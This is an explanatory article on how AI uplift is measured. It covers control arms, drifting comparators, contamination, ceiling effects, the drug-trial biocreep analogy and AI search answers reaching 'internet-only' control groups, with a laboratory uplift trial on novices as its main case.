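# Shifting baselines in the measurement of AI uplift

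## What is AI uplift, and what is it measured against?

AI uplift is the change in people's performance on a task that comes from access to an AI system, relative to a stated comparator. The comparator can be another group of people, an expert's score, an older AI model, or the state of the world in some past year. Researchers have estimated uplift for programmers, law students, customer-service staff and laboratory novices. In AI safety, the word usually concerns misuse, where a chatbot might let someone with little training do something that used to require an expert, such as making a biological weapon.

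Suppose a hundred people who have never repaired an appliance each get an afternoon, a toolbox and a washing machine that won't drain. Using a current chatbot, 62 of them fix their machines. How much the chatbot helped depends on what a similar group of a hundred people would have had instead. The table gives invented figures for five possible comparison groups.

| What the people without the chatbot have | Repairs out of 100 | Uplift from the chatbot |
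|---|---|---|
| The toolbox only | 9 | 53 points |
| The toolbox and a printed manual | 22 | 40 points |
| Web search and repair videos as of 2021 | 41 | 21 points |
| Web search today, with an AI-written answer above the links | 52 | 10 points |
| Last year's chatbot | 57 | 5 points |

All five figures are correct. The 53 points are the chatbot's gain over a situation that hardly anyone with a phone is ever in. The 21 points are roughly what modern AI has added to the older web, and the 5 points are what one year of progress has added to chatbots. Two people could therefore report uplifts of 5 and 53 points while agreeing completely about what the chatbot can do.

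### How a randomized uplift study works

A researcher would like to know how the same people would have done without the AI system. Nobody can observe this directly, because a novice who has just fixed the machine with help cannot fix it for the first time again without help. This unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual, and a randomized controlled trial is one way to estimate it.

The researcher recruits one pool of people and randomly assigns them to groups, called arms. The treatment arm gets the AI system being tested, and the control arm does not. Random assignment makes the arms similar on average in skill, patience and every other trait, including those nobody recorded, so the control arm's results can stand in for how the treatment arm would have done without it. The researcher also picks an outcome in advance, such as whether the machine drains by five o'clock, and compares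 the arms on it. This comparison usually gives the effect of having access to the system rather than using it, because the treatment arm's results include people who ignored the tool.

Designing a control arm takes many decisions, as a trial in a real laboratory shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. They could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read forums such as Reddit but not post there. The researchers blocked LLMs on these participants' laptops and on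 the network, and blocked email and messaging so that they couldn't ask friends for help. "Without AI" in this trial therefore meant using the mid-2025 web without LLMs or help from other people.

All participants had four hours of LLM training before assignment, and the people who judged success did not know which arm each participant was in. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 controls reported occasional use of AI tools, which is called contamination when it happens in a control arm. Excluding those four people did not change any conclusion.

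In the LLM arm, 4 of 77 people finished the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm. With so few successes, the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect. The results are more informative for one of the three tasks, keeping a line of human cells alive through repeated transfers, because more people succeeded at it: 68.8% of the LLM arm and 55.3% of the internet arm.

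### Three ways to state one result

Those percentages correspond to 53 successes and 24 failures with LLMs, and 42 successes and 34 failures without. Write *p* for the success rate with AI and *q* for the success rate in the control arm. There are three common ways to turn the pair into an uplift figure:

- The difference is *p* − *q*, which comes to 13.6 percentage points.
- The ratio is *p* / *q*, which comes to 1.25, so the LLM arm was about 25% more likely to succeed.
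- The odds ratio compares successes per failure, or [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]. The odds are 53/24 = 2.21 with LLMs and 42/34 = 1.24 without, and 2.21 divided by 1.24 is about 1.79.

Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, that readers often mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of success rates and so overestimate the effect, especially when success is common. Someone who reads 1.79 as "79% more likely to succeed" has roughly tripled the real figure. The difference in success rates can also mislead, because, as Higgins and colleagues point out, a gain of two percentage points may be trivial when it goes from 58% to 60% and important when it goes from 1% to 3%. The safest practice is to report both success rates so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves.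 All three formulas contain *q*, so a change in what the control arm can do will change all three results, by different amounts.

Hong and colleagues report a one-sided P value of 0.059 for the 13.6-point gap. If LLM access made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the LLM arm's favour about six times in a hundred. The result narrowly misses the customary cut-off of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, would require a much stricter 0.005 for a new causal claim. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a modest handicap to more than a doubling.

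*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which came out of an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol, recommends that uplift studies replace formal hypothesis tests with detailed description of how AI changes what people do. It argues that regulators do not yet face a single go/no-go decision that one number would settle. Description seems right for learning how novices go wrong, but a developer that has to judge whether its model has crossed a threshold still needs an estimate of the uplift's size, with a margin of error. A descriptive study also needs a comparator as much as a statistical one does.

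The AI side of the comparison also becomes outdated. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In the cloning task, 60 people in the LLM arm requested materials, but only 29 ended up with a combination and a method that could have worked. The trial therefore compares models from summer 2025 with the filtered internet available at that time.

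### Control conditions and baselines

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, separate two things that people tend to run together. A control condition belongs to one study, and its job is to identify what the AI system caused in that study. A baseline is a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A human baseline is a score or completion time from people, against which evaluators read a model's result. (Medical researchers also use "baseline" for measurements taken before a treatment starts; that sense plays no part here.)

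Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an account of how the company tested the model, contains all of these. In one trial, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Six worked with the internet only and formed the control arm, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 group provides a different comparator, the previous model. Its protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the Mythos Preview group. On a separate set of virology questions, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, compared with a human baseline of 0.221, the average score of experts. Anthropic states that its general baseline for measuring uplift is what people could achieve with the tools of 2023.

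A study with the right control condition can still be hard to compare with other studies. If one trial finds 10 points of uplift over web search and another finds 20 points over a printed manual, both may be sound, but nobody can tell from the two numbers which AI system helped more.

People who run uplift studies say this happens in practice. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. All 16 had conducted or were conducting at least one uplift study with an LLM. The interviews covered 16 distinct studies, of which nine had been published, four were under review, and three were likely to stay unpublished for proprietary or security reasons. Six of the studies dealt with biology, and 15 were randomized trials. They had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Two people coded each transcript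 for recurring themes.

The experts said that the resources given to control groups vary widely between studies. Some studies allow basic internet search or tools without AI, while others provide access to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee observed that people in a control group always have some technology, and that programmers had autocomplete long before AI coding assistants. The experts also proposed shared conventions for choosing controls and baselines.

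The finding is qualitative, and the sample leans heavily towards American academics and independent researchers, with only one interviewee from an AI company. But developers' own documents are consistent with it. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a trial with over 300 college students in which the control group revised for exams with resources such as Google Search and YouTube. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, cites a control condition that Anthropic specified as "2023 level online resources" and notes that this description leaves many choices open.

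Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people involved. The term also suggests a gain, although uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift study" a misnomer because access to AI did not improve performance in some trials.

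*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template that prevents much of this confusion, with slots for the population, the AI access, the effect, the counterfactual and the period. For the cell task, the completed sentence would read roughly as follows: among novices in a laboratory, assignment to the leading LLMs of mid-2025 changed the success rate by an estimated 13.6 points, compared with internet access without LLMs or outside help, over eight weeks. Most headlines about uplift omit the counterfactual and the period.

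### Why the figures matter

AI developers use uplift results as evidence when they decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks as documents that set thresholds at which a model's capabilities may require more scrutiny or more safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards.

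The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Above that threshold, the company plans to filter the model's conversations, control who may bypass the filters, and tighten security. "Significantly help" describes uplift, but the threshold's wording does not say what the uplift is measured against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that thresholds often refer to raising human capabilities without specifying whether the humans in the baseline already have AI. If a rule required safeguards at 15 points of uplift, the washing-machine chatbot would need them when measured against the web of 2021 but not against today's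 web.

Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. These requirements cover evaluations in general, and uplift studies are one kind of evidence developers can provide.

### Comparators that drift

A threshold may stand unchanged for years while the comparator behind it does not. Comparator drift is a change over time in what the comparator contains or how well it performs, while its label stays the same. Four comparators are prone to it:

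- The tools that controls receive change, because search engines increasingly include AI and so a control arm with "internet only" may be reading AI-written answers.
- People's willingness and ability to work unaided change as AI becomes part of ordinary work, so that those who agree to go without it may be unusual, or out of practice.
- Human reference scores age, as with the sequence-design task on which Anthropic compares its models with 57 specialists tested since 2018.
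- The earlier models used for comparison keep getting stronger, so a new model can look like a small step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, reports that on chemical and biological risks it differed "only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1, another recent model.

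## How does a moving comparator change the measured uplift?

Uplift measured as *p* − *q*, the success rate with AI minus the comparator's, can change because either rate changes:

change in uplift = change in *p* − change in *q*

Suppose that last year 38% of people with the newest model succeeded at some task, against 18% of people with ordinary tools. This year the figures are 45% and 30%. The success rate rose 7 points for people with the newest model and 12 points for the comparator group with ordinary tools, so uplift fell from 20 points to 15, even though the new model is better than the old one and both studies were sound.

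Several things besides the model change *p*. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that if researchers repeated a study with the same people six months later, they would know LLMs better and perform differently. Another expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Better ordinary tools can raise both *p* and *q*, since the treatment arm has those tools too. They will usually raise *q* more, because someone who already has a strong model gains less from a better search engine.

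### Two questions with different answers

Suppose also that novices with 2021 tools succeed at this task 10% of the time. This year's model then has two quite different uplifts, depending on the comparator.

| Comparator | Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 45% | 35 points | 4.5 |
| Today's ordinary tools | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 1.5 |

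The two rows are consistent. Success with ordinary tools has risen by 20 percentage points since 2021, and the model adds another 15, for a total of 35. In ratios, success with ordinary tools has tripled and the model multiplies it by another 1.5, for a 4.5-fold increase. A reader who knows all three success rates can calculate either row, but one who knows only that the model makes novices "1.5 times as likely to succeed" cannot calculate the 4.5-fold increase.

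Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand. The 15 points answer the question of what this model adds for people who already have today's tools. The 35 points answer the question of how far people's abilities have moved since 2021. (Some of that movement may have nothing to do with AI, if repair videos or laboratory kits also got better. To credit AI alone, a researcher would need a comparator with today's tools and no AI in them.)

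Over the past year, the amount the newest model adds fell from 20 points to 15, while the total change since 2021 rose from 28 points to 35. "Uplift is falling" is therefore correct about what each new model adds, but badly wrong about how much more novices can do now than in 2021.

We can therefore call an uplift figure biased only after saying which question it is supposed to answer. Medical trials have a similar problem when some patients in the control group get the treatment anyway. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains that whether this complicates the analysis depends on the trial's purpose. Analysts who want to learn what happens when doctors offer a treatment can compare the groups as randomized. If they want to learn what the treatment does to people who actually receive it, the treated patients in the control group complicate that comparison. Similarly,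 AI inside a search engine belongs in the control arm of a study of what a new model adds to ordinary life, but it contaminates the control arm of a study of what AI as a whole has added.

Safety researchers often want to know how well users would do after a model had been launched and they had had a few years to get better at using it. Neither the 15-point nor the 35-point figure measures this. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate it with how well users do with AI now. Researchers can specify most of the estimand by filling in the sentence template from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

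### How contamination dilutes the result

Even when the researcher chooses an AI-free comparator, the control arm sometimes doesn't stay AI-free. A patient in the control group of a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug, but a control participant in an uplift study can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists such "after hours" use among the problems particular to uplift studies.

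The effect on the result is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Let *c* be the share of controls who use AI, and assume that AI helps them exactly as much as it helps the treatment arm. Then:

measured control rate = *q* + *c*(*p* − *q*)

measured difference = (1 − *c*)(*p* − *q*)

If the true success rates are 20% without AI and 50% with it, and a quarter of the controls use AI, the control rate becomes 20 + 0.25 × 30, or 27.5%. The measured difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 22.5, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.82. By the usual sample-size formula, a researcher would need nearly twice as many participants to have the same chance of detecting the smaller difference.

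The formula depends on strong assumptions. The controls who use AI must be typical of their arm, get the full benefit, and keep what they learn to themselves. A control who passes on a chatbot's advice raises other people's results too, an indirect effect that Paskov and colleagues call spillover, as distinct from contamination.

Typicality is the assumption most likely to fail, since people who are stuck have more reason to cheat. Suppose that AI never makes anyone do worse and that, among 100 controls, 20 would succeed without AI, 30 would succeed only with it, and 50 would fail either way. In each row below, 25 of the 100 use AI.

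| Who the 25 are | Measured control rate | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Typical controls who get the full benefit | 27.5% | 22.5 points |
| Typical controls who get half the benefit | 23.75% | 26.25 points |
| People who succeed only with AI | 45% | 5 points |
| People whose result AI does not change | 20% | 30 points |

The same amount of contamination can therefore leave the result unchanged or remove most of it. A standard correction divides the measured difference by 1 − *c*. In the top row this gives 22.5 / 0.75 = 30, which is right, but for the people who succeed only with AI it gives 6.7, which is far from the right answer. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* describes the wider family of methods that includes this correction, and notes that the plain comparison of randomized groups underestimates the effect of taking a treatment when participants do not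 keep to their allocation.

Researchers can't apply even the simple correction if they didn't measure *c*. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers trials of complex mental-health treatments, found that few trials reported contamination, and that where researchers measured it, it was often modest but varied widely. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 76 controls reported using AI, which under the formula would reduce the difference by only about 5%.

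Dilution can be useful when its direction is certain. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines whether scientists publish more after they start using LLMs. One worry was that dating adoption by an author's first paper with detectable LLM use could itself produce a rise in measured output. The researchers therefore matched adopters with authors who had been equally productive in the same month and had no detected LLM use so far. Some of these controls adopted LLMs later, which would raise the control group's average and move the estimate towards zero if LLMs raise output. The association stayed positive anyway, so the researchers could treat the estimate as a lower bound. The same dilution is a problem when a developer is trying to show that its model is safe, because understating the uplift makes the model look safer.

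### Ceilings, and why ratios and differences disagree

Measured uplift has a ceiling effect because a success rate cannot go above 100%. If the comparator succeeds at rate *q*, uplift can be at most 1 − *q* as a difference or 1 / *q* as a ratio. Once 80% of controls succeed, no AI system can show more than 20 points of uplift or a ratio above 1.25.

As the comparator improves, the usual measures can also move in different directions. Consider an invented task in three successive years.

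| Year | Control arm | With AI | Difference | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of failure rates, control to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4.0 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 80% | 95% | 15 points | 1.19 | 4.0 |

Between years 1 and 2, the difference more than triples while the ratio of success rates halves. From the same four percentages, one analyst could report that uplift is rising sharply and another that it is falling sharply. By year 3 the ratio of success rates is close to 1, yet AI now prevents three out of every four failures. The right measure depends on the use. The difference, multiplied by the number of attackers who try, gives the expected number of extra successful attackers. The ratio of failure rates suits a hospital that wants fewer botched procedures.

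Drug regulators have had to choose between relative and absolute measures of effect. The US regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), discusses streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Over successive trials, fewer patients died in the placebo groups. So even if streptokinase prevented a constant proportion of deaths, it would prevent fewer deaths per hundred patients in later trials. The FDA used relative death rates for later drugs of this type because these seemed more stable as general care improved. The guidance notes that whether an effect counts as "constant" depends on the formula. In its example of four hypothetical studies, the failure rate on the drug is always three quarters of the placebo rate, but the difference between the rates ranges from 5 to 20 percentage points. Nobody has shown that AI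 uplift is stable on either scale.

An evaluator who expects most of the control group to succeed can make the task harder. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests obstacles such as short time limits, incomplete reagents and mislabelled samples, which a control group without AI might struggle to diagnose. It also recommends measuring success at several points along a protocol, so that a study can still detect differences when nearly everyone passes the easy steps or fails the last one. But adding obstacles changes the task. An evaluator who does so every year to keep the control group's success rate at 20% will have a sensitive test each time but no way to compare results across years.

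### When the comparator gets worse

Drift can also inflate measured uplift. Suppose people with the model still succeed 45% of the time, but the control arm's rate falls from 30% to 20% because people have lost practice at working unaided. Measured uplift rises from 15 to 25 percentage points, even though the model hasn't changed. The 25 points correctly measure how much people now depend on the model, but they don't show that anyone can do more than before, because the success rate with the model is still 45%.

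Antibiotic trials provide a parallel. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, imagines researchers comparing a new antibiotic with vancomycin, an older one with a good record, in patients whose infections have become resistant to vancomycin. Vancomycin's name and dose are unchanged, but it no longer works in these patients. If the two drugs do equally well, the researchers may conclude that both work when neither does.

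Opposite drifts in the control arm can cancel out. If better search tools raise its success rate by 8 points and fading skills lower it by 8, *q* does not change. A steady control rate is therefore weak evidence that the control condition has stayed the same.

### Small steps that add up

Repeatedly replacing the comparator with the latest model causes a different problem. Suppose novices begin with a 10% success rate, each of eight releases makes them 1.25 times as likely to succeed as they were with the previous one, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards once its models make novices five times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

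| Release | Success rate | Ratio to previous release | Ratio to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 15.6% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 24.4% | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 38.1% | 1.25 | 3.81 |
| 7 | 47.7% | 1.25 | 4.77 |
| 8 | 59.6% | 1.25 | 5.96 |

The eighth release passes the fivefold limit. If the developer compares each release only with the previous one, it will see 1.25 eight times and never act. To keep the total within fivefold over eight equal steps, it would have to cap each step at about 1.22, and a longer series would need a lower cap.

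Sampling error makes the early steps very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12.5% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 2,500 people in each arm. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants in total. A developer could run an honest trial for each of the first few releases and find no statistically significant uplift in any of them, even though the total uplift was already well on its way to the limit.

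The multiplication is valid only if every comparison uses the same task and the same kind of people. It also assumes that people's performance with a model stays the same between the trial that tests it as the new model and the later trial that uses it as the comparator. If people get better at using it in between, the product of the measured steps will be too small, because no step includes that improvement.

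One interviewed expert called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large change in absolute capability. Whether a safety decision should depend on the latest change or the total change is a disputed policy question that cannot be settled by arithmetic.

### Biocreep in drug trials

In medicine, small losses of effectiveness can add up unnoticed when each new drug is compared with the previous one. If a treatment already prevents deaths, doctors usually can't ethically give patients in a trial a placebo instead. Researchers may then run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by less than a margin fixed in advance. Some loss of effectiveness may be acceptable if the new drug is safer or easier to take. But if drug B passes against A, C against B, and D against C, each can be slightly worse than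 the last. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, uses the term biocreep for the concern that such a series could end with drugs no better than a placebo.

Fleming illustrates the danger with three generations of antifungal drugs for patients with fever and low white-cell counts. Regulators approved the first drug in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. In a non-inferiority trial, the second drug matched the first, with a 49% success rate for both. The next trial used the second drug as the comparator for a third, voriconazole, which succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second drug. The second drug's rate had fallen from 49% largely because the researchers had changed the definition of persistent fever. In 2001 an FDA advisory committee found the evidence for voriconazole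 inadequate for this use. Fleming warns that with a looser margin of 15 or 20 percentage points, voriconazole could have passed and then become the comparator for a fourth generation.

It is less clear how often this happens. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated sequences of one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, with 1,000 runs for each setting. When every drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, a drug with little or no benefit won approval in at most 6% of runs, and in many settings it never did. They then let the share of patients who respond to this class of drugs fall steadily from 95% to 45% over the sequence. In the worst setting the figure rose to 16.3%, and it was still 10.2% with much larger trials. It reached up to 48% when the simulated analysis also ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's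 estimated effect. The runs that approved such drugs also tended to begin with an overestimate of the original drug's effect, which the later comparisons then relied on.

GAO found no evidence of biocreep among the drug applications it reviewed, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). This is only mildly reassuring, because GAO also notes that without a placebo group nobody can tell whether biocreep has occurred. The title of an observational study of registered and published trials states a gloomier conclusion: *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*.

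Poor trial conduct makes the problem worse. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants cross over to the other arm, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because crossover makes the arms' results more alike. The same applies to a safety study meant to show no meaningful uplift, where contamination between arms biases the result towards the one the sponsor wants. A finding of no uplift therefore needs stricter checks on the control arm than a finding of large uplift.

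The analogy with AI has limits. The first is that biocreep is a hidden loss of effectiveness, while the hidden change in AI is a gain, because models are getting better. This change accumulates more dependably in AI than in medicine because successive AI releases mostly move in one direction. In the simulations by Everson-Stewart and Emerson, the standard drug's true effect tended to go up and down over a sequence, so some of the steps cancelled.

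The remedies used in drug trials don't transfer neatly to AI either. FDA officials told the auditors that after a non-inferiority approval they would most likely keep the original comparator for later trials, unless the newer drug had proved superior. Newer AI models usually are superior, so that exception would apply to almost every release. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* proposes tying margins to the original placebo-controlled data, which works as long as those data still reflect the old drug's effect. But uplift researchers can often include the untreated arm that drug researchers have to leave out, because asking volunteers to work without AI is inconvenient but rarely unethical.

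### Pauly's shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly did much to popularize the phrase "shifting baselines" with a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. Over several careers, a fishery can lose most of its fish while no one scientist sees more than a moderate decline. As a result, these scientists set recovery targets that are too low.

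Pauly's remedy was to take old evidence seriously, including anecdotes. One was about a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because there was no market for them. A biologist who began work there decades later would have had no reason to consider tuna part of the normal catch.

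With AI, this has happened within a few years. Someone who began evaluating models in 2025 may assume that a novice ordinarily has a competent chatbot, much as Pauly's younger scientists thought a depleted sea was normal. But forgetting is only a small part of the problem in AI, because evaluators often move the comparator deliberately and in writing. They are right to do so when they want to measure what a new model adds today. Pauly was also describing a loss that hardly anyone wanted, whereas people welcome much of what novices can newly do, even though it comes with a risk of misuse.

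The evidence also differs. Fisheries scientists can estimate past fish numbers from old logbooks and catch records. But an uplift researcher who invents a laboratory task in 2026 has no record of how novices would have done on it in 2021, unless someone tested them on a very similar task at the time.

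## What happens to an internet-only control group when search contains AI?

Many biology uplift studies tell their control arm to use "the internet only". In 2023, people who followed that instruction typed a query into Google and got a page of links. Chatbots were separate websites, so researchers could tell people not to visit them. In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes from web pages. They usually appear above the links. Someone who follows the same instruction in 2026 will read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot, and may not realise it.

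RAND and OpenAI had each published a biology uplift study a few months before that launch. Hong and colleagues describe the tasks in these early studies as text-based protocol planning and information retrieval. Neither study found a statistically significant advantage for people who had a language model as well as the internet. Both are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have improved so much and the internet their control groups used has changed.

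### How far AI answers have spread

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sampled 12,000 queries from collections of real searches and ran them on Google in 2024 and again in 2025, across 243 countries. AI Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of these queries that returned an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were identical in both years, changes in people's search habits cannot explain the rise.

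How often people see AI answers in search depends heavily on which country they search from. In 2025, AI Overviews appeared on 55% to 70% of the queries in most countries that had them, but on only 7.4% in Iceland, and they weren't available at all in France, Turkey or China. If a team in Boston and a team in Paris had both given their control groups Google that year, only the Boston group would have had AI answers.

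Whether a search returns an AI Overview also depends on the subject of the query. In 2024 about 1% of Covid queries returned one, and in 2025 about 66% did. Aral and colleagues attribute the increase to a policy decision, and note that companies rarely announce such decisions. This is awkward for uplift researchers, because a company can change what the control arm reads about infectious disease between two trials without telling anyone.

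A later audit gives a much lower overall figure. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and ran each in a fresh browser in the United States, so that search history could not affect the results. They found that 13.7% returned an AI Overview. But just over half of the queries were about sport, where people following a match mostly type a team's name, and the rates for other kinds of query were very different.

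| Kind of query | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| All queries | 13.7% |
| Sport | 9.8% |
| Health | 26.6% |
| Science | 39.9% |
| Six words or more | 58.1% |
| Any question | 64.7% |
| Questions that begin with "how" | 84.3% |

Novices in a laboratory ask long questions, often about science and often beginning with "how", so the 13.7% figure is probably far below what an unfiltered control arm would see.

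### Taking the AI answers out again

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment that removed AI Overviews from people's own browsers. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google and Chrome through a site for paid study participants, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. Google looked as usual for 396 people. For another 374, the extension deleted any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

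When a search triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked through to an outside website 0.38 times per search on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had deleted it. These searches ended without such a click 72% of the time when the overview was shown and 54% of the time when it was deleted. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared.

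People were no less satisfied without the overviews. In a survey at the end, both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95% of each group had noticed no change or weren't sure.

People who saw AI Overviews read fewer sources, so the feature had changed how they searched. Researchers can remove it with hardly anyone noticing, which lowers the risk that control participants will resent missing out or look for AI elsewhere. The satisfaction result is less useful than it looks, because Agarwal and Sen did not test whether people found correct answers, and a person can be happy with a wrong one. The experiment therefore does not show how much AI Overviews raise a control group's success rate on a hard task.

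Many people in the AI Mode group dropped out, and some installed other extensions that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed rated Google only about 3 out of 5 on average, and the full group's average would probably have been lower, because the least happy people had left. Since some users go out of their way to avoid AI in search, even an unfiltered "internet only" arm will include both people who search with AI and people who have blocked it.

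In this experiment, 42% of ordinary searches triggered an AI Overview in early 2026. Other American figures are 67% in 2025 and 13.7% in spring 2026. The three teams used different queries, so the drop across their figures isn't evidence that Google was withdrawing the feature. Only Aral and colleagues ran the same queries twice, so only their figures show a trend.

If 42% of searches return an AI Overview, almost every control participant will see AI-written text. People in the ordinary Google group who stayed for the full two weeks made 98 searches on average, which implies about 40 AI Overviews each. Most of them would have gained much less than someone with a chatbot, because an overview answers a single query and doesn't help with the hours of work that follow. Overviews can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews against the pages cited for them and found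 that 11.0% lacked support. Counting everyone who sees an overview as fully contaminated would make *c* nearly 1 in the dilution formula, and dividing by 1 − *c* would then produce an implausibly large uplift.

### A control arm behind a firewall

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025, had an unusually strict control arm. The researchers counted AI inside search as AI, so the firewalls that kept the control group off chatbot websites also blocked AI Overviews. The researchers supplied the laptops and phones, had the two arms work in separate spaces, and used software to log what people did online. They told all participants not to study the tasks at home.

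They could not enforce that last rule. Four of the 76 controls admitted using AI tools, and said they had done so in no more than a quarter of the sessions. That is little AI use, but the figure relies on people reporting that they broke the rules.

The trial's controls saw no AI Overviews, although a novice at home in Boston that summer would have seen them on many searches. The trial therefore measured what language models added to a web without AI answers, which is closer to the web of 2023 than to the one most Americans were using at the time.

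The treatment changed during the trial. Participants in the LLM arm got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Anyone who finished a task in July used older models. This makes the trial more realistic, since real users also switch to new models, but the result reflects a mixture of models and isn't a clean reference point for any one of them.

Although the LLM arm did no better at completing all three core tasks (5.2% against 6.6%), some of the trial's other measures favoured it. Its participants succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner on average. The researchers also split the four tasks after the initial pipetting test into 22 steps, and a larger share of the LLM arm than of the controls reached each step except one. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the LLM arm and 62.5% of the controls succeeded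 at the cell task (P = 0.025). This last comparison needs some caution because the people who kept attending may differ between the arms in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

The controls also had YouTube, which both arms rated the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how to hold a pipette, and neither is easy to learn from text.

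### A bad forecast of the control arm

Researchers have to guess the control arm's success rate before the trial starts so they can decide how many people to recruit. Hong and colleagues based their guesses on pilot simulations, and the table compares those guesses with the trial's results.

| Task | Expected success of controls | Actual success of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% |
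| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% |

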